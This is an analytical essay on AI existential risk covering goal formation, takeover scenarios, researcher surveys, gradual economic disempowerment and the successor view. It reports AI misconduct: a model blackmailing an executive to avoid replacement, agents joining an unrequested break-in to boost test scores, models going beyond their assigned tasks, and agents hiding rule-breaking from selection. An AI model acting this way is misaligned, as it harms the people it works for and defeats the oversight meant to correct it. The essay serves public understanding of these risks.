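The thesis does depend on the system having a goal that extends into the future. A program whose only goal is to answer the current question has no reason to keep itself running afterward. If all AI systems were like this, LeCun's conclusion would be much better supported. However, companies now sell agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, because customers will pay for them.

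### What training puts into a machine

Many goals that sound kind would also be disastrous. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that tries to increase the number of smiles because its designers used smiles as a measure of happiness. It could rearrange human faces into permanent smiles, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Smiles measure happiness only while people smile for the usual reasons, so the measure fails once a powerful machine starts to produce smiles in other ways.

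Developers no longer write goals into AI systems in this way. They train a large network on human writing, then adjust it to produce more of the behaviour they reward. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built the recent form of the argument around this method in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article calls the book the most extreme expression of the fear that AI will end in catastrophe.

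Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that nobody can read a system's goals from the billions of numbers inside it. Training selects for behaviour, and a system could behave well for many different reasons. Their main comparison is with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food. It gave humans a taste for sweetness, and humans later used chemistry to invent sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to diverge from its training in a similar way once it has new options. Since few possible goals include living humans, they conclude that everyone would die. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement.

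Their conclusion applies to methods like today's. Aaron Scher, of the same institute, told TVW that superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. This leaves open the possibility that better methods would work.

The comparison with evolution is also disputable. Natural selection had no intention and could not inspect its results, whereas developers can test a system, find a fault and retrain it. They also start by training it on human writing, which is full of human values. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with values like ours. So far the reverse seems true. Nobody knows how to train a language model that cares only about pi, but language models pick up a broad grasp of what people care about from their training. For example, a current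 model will suggest machinery and suppliers if a factory owner asks how to make more paperclips.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that grasping human values is not the same as having them, like the swindler. Experiments on current models give each side something:

- In 2025 Anthropic placed sixteen leading models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The models acted as Omohundro predicted, but the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement.
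- Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, in some cases saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something general about good and bad character, which supports the optimists, but a small amount of training was enough to corrupt it.
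- About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nobody had asked for a break-in, so this looks like instrumental convergence, but the agents wanted a better test score and did not seem to want power for its own sake.

I don't expect such results to settle the matter, because none of these models is a superintelligence. Bostrom's theory also predicts that a machine with harmful goals would behave well as long as doing so served those goals. Both sides therefore expect a weak system to behave well, though an indifferent system not yet clever enough to hide its goals should sometimes reveal them.

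### One agent against everybody else

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. It could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. Such dominance is most plausible if the machine goes from human level to far beyond it within days, as he thought possible. If the change takes years, other machines may reach a similar level, and people will have more time to respond.

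A superintelligence would also need someone or something to run the power stations and make the chips. If it killed everyone before it had robots to do this work, it would soon stop running. But it could wait until it had the robots, or pay people to build them, so this obstacle might delay a takeover without preventing one.

Some critics object that the argument assumes a single mind with a single goal. Omohundro gave a reason to expect a unified goal. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay to travel from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it will have less money than when it started. An agent that can examine itself has an incentive to remove such preferences. In the limit, according to a theorem in economics, it will act as if it were maximising a single quantity.

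Bostrom was less sure, observing that an agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if nobody is trying to exploit them, so it may not bother to correct them. A superintelligence might then keep conflicting tendencies, some of which might favour people. But this inconsistency would not make it safe, since humans are inconsistent too and still wiped out the baiji.

In 2019, Drexler proposed an alternative in which superhuman ability comes from many specialised services instead of one agent with its own plans. Each service would do a limited task, and people would decide how to combine them. If customers were content with this arrangement, it would remove much of the danger. But separate systems can act together. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were all taking the same test, though, and cooperation would be harder for systems with conflicting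 goals.

Bostrom accepted that equally powerful rivals complicate his thesis, since seizing resources may not be worthwhile when others have already secured them, so rival machines might restrain one another. This would protect people only if at least one powerful machine cared about them or found them useful.

### Trade and mercy

A superintelligence might choose to trade with people rather than fight them, offering cures and inventions in return for labour, land or permission to use their power stations. Bostrom agreed that helping people might sometimes be a machine's best way to reach its goal. But he wrote that if a machine that calculates pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Trade is safest when neither side can simply take what it wants, and a superintelligence might be able to do so.

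A binding promise from a superintelligence would help protect people. Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, because it would otherwise miss out on profitable deals. But people would have to verify that goal in a mind more capable than their own, while they still had something to offer it.

Mercy might be more dependable, because it would take so few resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that could build solar collectors in space could leave people the whole planet and lose almost nothing, so it would not have to love them to spare them. Bostrom similarly argued that if machines had benevolent goals, even a tiny share of the benefits could guarantee everyone a very long and good life.

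The paperclip machine would not spare even that share, because it gives human welfare no weight. A machine trained on human writing is more likely to have at least some concern for people, so this objection is stronger against the superintelligences that developers might actually build. At first, though, the machine would have only the Earth to work with, and leaving it alone would mean giving up the only resources it had. It might also care about something that only resembles people, just as our liking for sweetness extends to artificial sweeteners.

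Bostrom mentions one selfish reason a superintelligence might show mercy. If it suspected that it was living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and that its treatment of weaker minds was being observed, it might spare them as a precaution. Following Good's Meta-Golden Rule would then have the practical benefit that Vinge found so hard to identify, but nobody can say how seriously such a machine would take the possibility that it was in a simulation.

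### Vinge's fate beyond extinction

An indifferent superintelligence would have no use for people except as raw material. Vinge thought it might be worse if machines did have a use for minds like ours. He asked readers to consider the different ways people relate to animals. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible, but the comparison still didn't reassure him.

Vinge expected a superhuman world to have plenty of jobs ideal for minds of roughly human ability, such as controlling machines or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. He drew on the idea of a "Society of Mind", in which a mind is made of many simpler components, and thought a strongly superhuman mind would have some very competent ones. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals, and would be "more like whales than humans", while others would be very human-like. Even if none of them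 were flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing to humanity left.

Whether this would be worse than extinction depends largely on whether the components could suffer. Vinge described at least some of them as self-aware, so suffering is a serious possibility.

His comparison with animals also weakens the hope that trade would protect people. Humans keep billions of chickens alive because the birds are useful to them, but mostly in conditions that nobody would choose for themselves. A stronger mind can likewise have good reason to preserve a weaker one without having any reason to treat it well.

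### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, using responses collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake.

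Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. The same question in the 2023 survey produced a mean of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent from 1,321 researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the new survey, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

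Scher told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". This overstates the result, because the question also covers futures in which people survive but are left powerless. Respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the probability at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more.

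The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and everyone answered before the incidents of 2026. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He argued that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that researchers received randomly chosen versions of the question, and that all three versions had medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. This answers the worry about wording well, but it doesn't show whether people who shared Dietterich's doubts were less likely to reply.

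Other surveys suggest that extinction is not researchers' main worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can worry more about something else and still think the risk is 10 per cent. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that the most common choice for the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use by people.

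Some people at AI companies are more worried. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, publicly agreed with him. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The table combines figures from SMARTmania, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

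| Person | Estimate | Outcome and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom", which people define differently |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction, no period given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction within ten years |
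| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction, no period given |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | "doom", which people define differently |

These people are not a representative sample. Irving and Nanda, for instance, gave their figures in interviews with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say.

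Modest disagreements about each premise can produce this enormous range. If someone gives each of the argument's four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With 50 per cent for each premise, the result is about 6 per cent, and with 10 per cent it is 0.01 per cent, which is LeCun's upper limit. A low estimate may also reflect doubt that anybody will build a superintelligence soon. In the Cybernews poll, 69.6 per cent of researchers thought that building one would first require a technological breakthrough.

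## Displacement by competition, without a takeover

Machines could displace people without attacking anyone. A company might replace its staff with AI because the AI costs less, and a government might do the same with its clerks and soldiers. If enough organisations did this, people could end up with no economic role and little power, even though every machine had done what its owner asked.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a version of this fear to a wide public. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". Joy traced his unease to meeting Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. One of his premises was that people might drift into depending on machines. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000), a hostile reply, says Joy thought the manifesto of Theodore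 Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had expressed such concerns well. The fullest account of how this drift might happen appeared in 2025.

### Institutions that need people

Economies, states and cultures serve most people tolerably well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to deliberate actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

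Companies grow, ship and serve coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they earn money from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and pay for labour about 60 per cent. If AI did the work more cheaply, that pay would go by default to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to produce what everyone else needs. A manager who wanted to keep human staff would face competitors with lower costs. Students would hesitate to spend years learning a skill that a machine might soon have, so employers would have fewer skilled people to hire.

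States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. This need has given governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it limits even dictators, whose police can refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would have much less reason to provide schools or rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it gets its income from sources such as oil.

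*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison, but it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for a good deal of public welfare. Those two countries support the narrower conclusion that a state can look after its people without giving them much say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained so, which suggests that a state's source of income doesn't by itself determine how much say its people have.

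Culture, in the broad sense of beliefs, customs and art, has also depended on people to sustain it. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep an idea going among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

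An unhealthy institution can influence a healthy one that might otherwise correct it, such as a state that regulates a market. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government supports everyone with money from AI, people depend on the state more than ever at a time when it no longer needs them.

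Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People might be richer than they are today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to obtain food, land or energy even though the world produced more than ever.

The milder outcome could be hard to notice, because average wages can rise while labour's share of output falls. In the United States that share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, on the government figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable. The 2026 paper estimates that more automation would lower the share further and raise average wages. Average wages equal labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so if the share halved from 60 to 30 per cent while output per worker tripled, wages would rise by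 half.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also change the machines' traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Darwin's reasoning to AI. Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy whatever works best. After many generations, the most common systems will have traits that helped them spread, whether or not anyone wanted them.

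Suppose most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent has all the options the others have, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes make more money, which will tempt rivals to copy it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they expand an AI's influence at the expense of people, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it helps people develop systems that are more intelligent but harder for humans to understand.

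For now, however, people do the selecting, and they can select for obedience. Farmers turned the descendants of wolves into sheepdogs by breeding from obedient animals. OpenAI made a similar choice when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond its assigned tasks in tests.

People can select AI systems only for behavior they notice, and an agent that hides its rule-breaking looks like an obedient one. Hendrycks also expects people to check AI systems less often as months go by without a mistake. If the systems eventually design their own successors, many generations could pass in minutes, with no person selecting among them.

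### Wages below the cost of living

Suppose a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, including its electricity, repairs and purchase price. An employer who cares only about cost will not pay a person more than $2 an hour for the same work. If the person's food, housing and other necessities cost $5 for every hour worked, they cannot live on that wage. Retraining will not help if a machine can do the next job for $2 an hour as well. A minimum wage of $5 will not help either, because the employer can use the machine instead.

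Automation has not had this result so far. Looms and calculators took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work, where pay rose as the economy became more productive. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. The wage argument therefore holds only if machines can also do the new tasks, including physical ones.

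Matthew Barnett worked out what such a machine would do to wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He started from a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b set how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

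wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, and the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful. AGI that could do any job would count as labour. With the illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the wage would fall by 84 per cent if AGI multiplied labour a hundredfold and nothing else changed. If AGI also multiplied capital a hundredfold, the wage would return to its old level.

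However, nobody can create a hundred times as much land. If land enters the formula with an exponent of 0.1, and b drops to 0.3, the wage falls by 37 per cent even when labour and capital both grow a hundredfold. Better technology could more than offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he doesn't expect technology to improve for ever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which he considers physically implausible.

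When only humans work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduces the number of workers, which pushes wages back up. AGI would remove this floor if it needed less energy than a person to do the same work. The formula gives no dates, but Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

### What comparative advantage secures

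Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or clean five rooms, while a person can write one report or clean two rooms. In the time it takes to clean one room, the machine could write two reports, but the person could write only half of one. More gets done if the person cleans and the machine writes.

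Comparative advantage implies that people can still find work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If a machine costs $2 an hour, it can clean a room for 40 cents. A person who cleans two rooms an hour can therefore charge no more than 80 cents an hour, which is too little to eat on, even though the employer and the cleaner both gain from the arrangement.

The cleaner does much better if machines are scarce. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human-level AGIs would face the same kind of constraint as a skilled worker, who cannot teach at a university while working on an assembly line. If demand for reports pushed the price of a machine up to $20 an hour, cleaning a room by machine would cost $4 and the person could earn up to $8. One reader of the essay replied that robots would cost about a twentieth as much as people and that any company refusing to use them would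 go out of business.

They disagree mainly about how fast the number of machines can grow compared with the demand for their work. Companies are trying to build more. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that construction of US data centres reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier.

The cost of living could change too. Machines might make food and housing so cheap that a wage of $2 an hour would be plenty. But machines also use land and energy. If their owners outbid farmers for both, food could become more expensive even as computing became almost free.

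People who could not live on wages might live on investments. Someone whose necessities cost $10,000 a year would need $200,000 in assets at a 5 per cent return. Many people own far less and would depend on redistribution. *Position* recommends taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and says governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to help citizens.

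Some customers may also prefer a human to a machine that does the job equally well. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that may stay scarce. Robots could not compete for jobs in which being human was part of the service, so wages could be high. But customers would need a source of income, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can already offer unlimited affection and patience.

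### The comparison with horses

The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well as before, but tractors did it so cheaply that a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer of them. It adds that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

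People, however, own the machines and elect governments, while horses owned nothing and had no vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this difference when it says that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Pensioners are a more encouraging comparison. Employers no longer need their labour, but democracies pay them large sums, partly because they vote.

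Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people won their political rights partly because states needed them as workers and soldiers. Pensioners aren't a counterexample, because younger people still do the work and expect to draw pensions themselves. No democracy has yet had to support a population in which almost nobody's work was needed.

### Would everybody lose power?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that all humans would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that some people would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them, and that governments could heavily tax any wages AI systems earned. He expects a small group to end up with most of the power. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times as likely as every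 human losing power while AI does what its developers want.

In an online discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, one reader similarly observed that he knew very little about what the companies he held shares in were doing, yet such companies still work for their owners' benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that people who hand decisions to AI must lose the proceeds. But people without shares can take little comfort from it, because they would be displaced whether the power went to machines or to a few hundred owners.

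Even the owners might be less secure than they seem. Property protects people only while a state enforces it, and someone who can no longer earn a wage cannot recover from losing their savings. Kulveit and colleagues recall that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. The history of the monarchy also partly supports Davidson, because English kings noticed that they were losing power and one of them fought a civil war over it.

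Davidson thinks people would have time to respond to a gradual loss. He asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost everything, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, however, that seeing the danger doesn't remove the incentive to compete. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence would give up growth and military strength, so it would need other countries to do the same. Economic theory can't settle whether a handful of governments could agree to this, because that depends on diplomacy.

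Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave people with nothing to do but watch. Nearly every reaction in them makes matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better at organising, since many are highly skilled. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps cushioning job losses better than the United States. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that the expectation of the technological singularity could cause before the machines themselves exist.

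Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete, though resistance may not succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work only against employers who need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could stop protests before they begin. People therefore have more bargaining power now than they would once most jobs were gone.

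### Jobs in 2026

The most discussed evidence of AI displacing workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed its records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

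The 19 per cent figure is the employment gap between the more and less exposed groups, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that employment in the exposed group fell by about 11 per cent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the less exposed group grew by about 10 per cent. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay changed little.

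Some details suggest AI is a cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers. Young people also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which a language model can learn, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practice.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025. Other possible causes of the gap include higher interest rates, remote work and a slump in the technology industry. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for interest rates and remote work, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap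 is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of it AI caused.

A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so it can't explain any earlier decline. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as still at a very early stage.

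The wider American labour market showed no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But they had added an average of 86,000 a month from January to October, compared with fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025. Hindustan Times attributes part of the recovery to the AI boom, since building data centres creates work for construction firms and factories.

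Low unemployment is less reassuring than it sounds, because the workforce has shrunk as older people retire and the government restricts immigration. The Straits Times also says that young Americans have "virtually been locked out of the labour market". That fits the payroll study but doesn't identify the cause.

These figures are very weak evidence of whether competition will eventually displace people. The wage argument concerns machines that can do nearly every job, and no existing system can. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore fit both their model and the optimists' view. The gap among young workers does not distinguish the two views either, since earlier technologies also closed some routes into work while total employment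 grew.

Employment figures also don't measure political power. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much elections still affect what governments do. A steep fall in labour's share of income would be evidence for their scenario, especially if pay also fell for experienced workers in the jobs where AI now assists them.

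## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Most people who expect machines to displace humanity think it would be the worst thing that could happen, but a minority holds the successor view, that it would be acceptable or even good for worthy machine minds to take humanity's place. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave an early version in 1964, when he told the BBC that people should regard it as a privilege "to be stepping stones to higher things", according to TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026).

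### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the best-known version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and extended the trend in computing power to the point where machines would match it. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that the two lines on his graph crossed in 2028.

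Moravec argued that culture had so far needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, they could pass knowledge directly from one generation to the next without humans, and human DNA would be "out of a job". In passages collected on organism.earth, he describes humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but denies that this means oblivion.

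Hans Moravec accepted the replacement of humans by machines calmly because he thought of the machines as our children. People would benefit from their labour for a while, then the machines would leave to seek their fortunes and humans, like aged parents, would fade away. In 1995 he told an interviewer that robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children does, according to a record of predictions kept by Elon University. But he also said in that interview that the machines would make us "extinct in our present form", and called this the best thing we could hope for. Charles Platt reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec wasn't worried because he expected the robots to love us.

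Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them" because he expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and brains until they had become machines themselves. The machines that inherit the Earth would therefore include former humans, which makes his version easier to accept than one in which separate robots inherit everything.

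Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would split into "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would want to forbid it because the machines might destroy humanity. He thought the dispute could end in a war that killed billions, since the Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, though the prospect frightened him.

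It is unclear how many people in the AI industry hold the successor view. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, argues that Moravec's vision found a receptive audience there and helps explain why companies keep building machines they consider dangerous. But two of his examples, the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, don't fit well. Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but then said yes and that he wanted people to transform themselves. According to Wright, Andreessen wants humanity to master the cosmos.

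*Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his dinner guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The story comes second-hand from one guest, so it can't show how common the attitude is.

### The argument in premises

The most prominent recent defender is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable:

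- No government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four points. The last is doubtful among humans, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries, but the gap between people and chimpanzees is closer to what Sutton has in mind.

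Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen. Ageing is also inevitable, and people are right to regret much of what it does to them. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), the physicist Eric Chaisson leaves a similar gap. He calls it "quite ordinary" that new forms of complexity should emerge and perhaps supplant humanity, but something ordinary can still be terrible for those it happens to.

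Sutton acknowledged that some forms of succession would be bad. He welcomed it in general because he thought people should take the point of view of the universe, which has produced stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing designed minds. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The case for thinking that a machine future would be good can be set out as follows:

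1. What makes a future valuable is the intelligence, experience or creativity in it, whatever body or machine these belong to.
2. Machines could have far more of these than humans.
3. Therefore a future of machines could be better than a human one.

The first premise is attractive because hardly anyone would call the life of a kind and thoughtful alien worthless just because it was not human. Minsky's figures show how much might follow from the second premise. He thought mind children could think a million times faster than we do, so an hour would seem to them as long as a human lifetime. If experienced time is what counts, 8,000 such machines would have as much of it as 8 billion people.

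The conclusion is only that a machine future could be better. Showing that people should accept their own replacement requires the further premise that people should give up their place whenever the future would be better without them. The three imagined futures below challenge different parts of the argument.

### Conscious successors that remember us

Suppose people gradually stop having children, and the last humans die comfortably of old age. Machines with rich conscious lives remain. They study human history, enjoy human music and sometimes miss us.

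The future most favourable to the successor view is one in which the machines have intelligence, experience and creativity, and nobody has died violently. Anyone who thinks that something has still been lost must deny that those three qualities are all that matter.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could exchange it for something more valuable. The owner of a fine old painting, for example, might refuse to destroy it even if doing so would somehow create a better one. If humanity is valuable in this way, even better machines would not fully make up for its loss.

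Cohen's reason is not absolute, however, and nothing can be preserved forever. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), Moravec told a journalist who visited him in 2026 that no species lasts forever and that he saw nothing evil in AI replacing humans. If humanity must end at some point, leaving heirs who remember it is better than leaving none. But people who could live for another million years would still have reason to do so.

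### Capable successors that feel nothing

If the machines were brilliant engineers and mathematicians but had no conscious experience, nothing would be pleasant or painful for them. Bostrom, who introduced the paperclip machine, compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children".

This future forces defenders of the argument to choose between the values listed in the first premise. If experience is what matters, the second premise is false, because these machines have none. If intelligence or creativity matters by itself, the argument succeeds, but few people would accept its implication that everyone capable of enjoyment should be replaced with machines that experience nothing.

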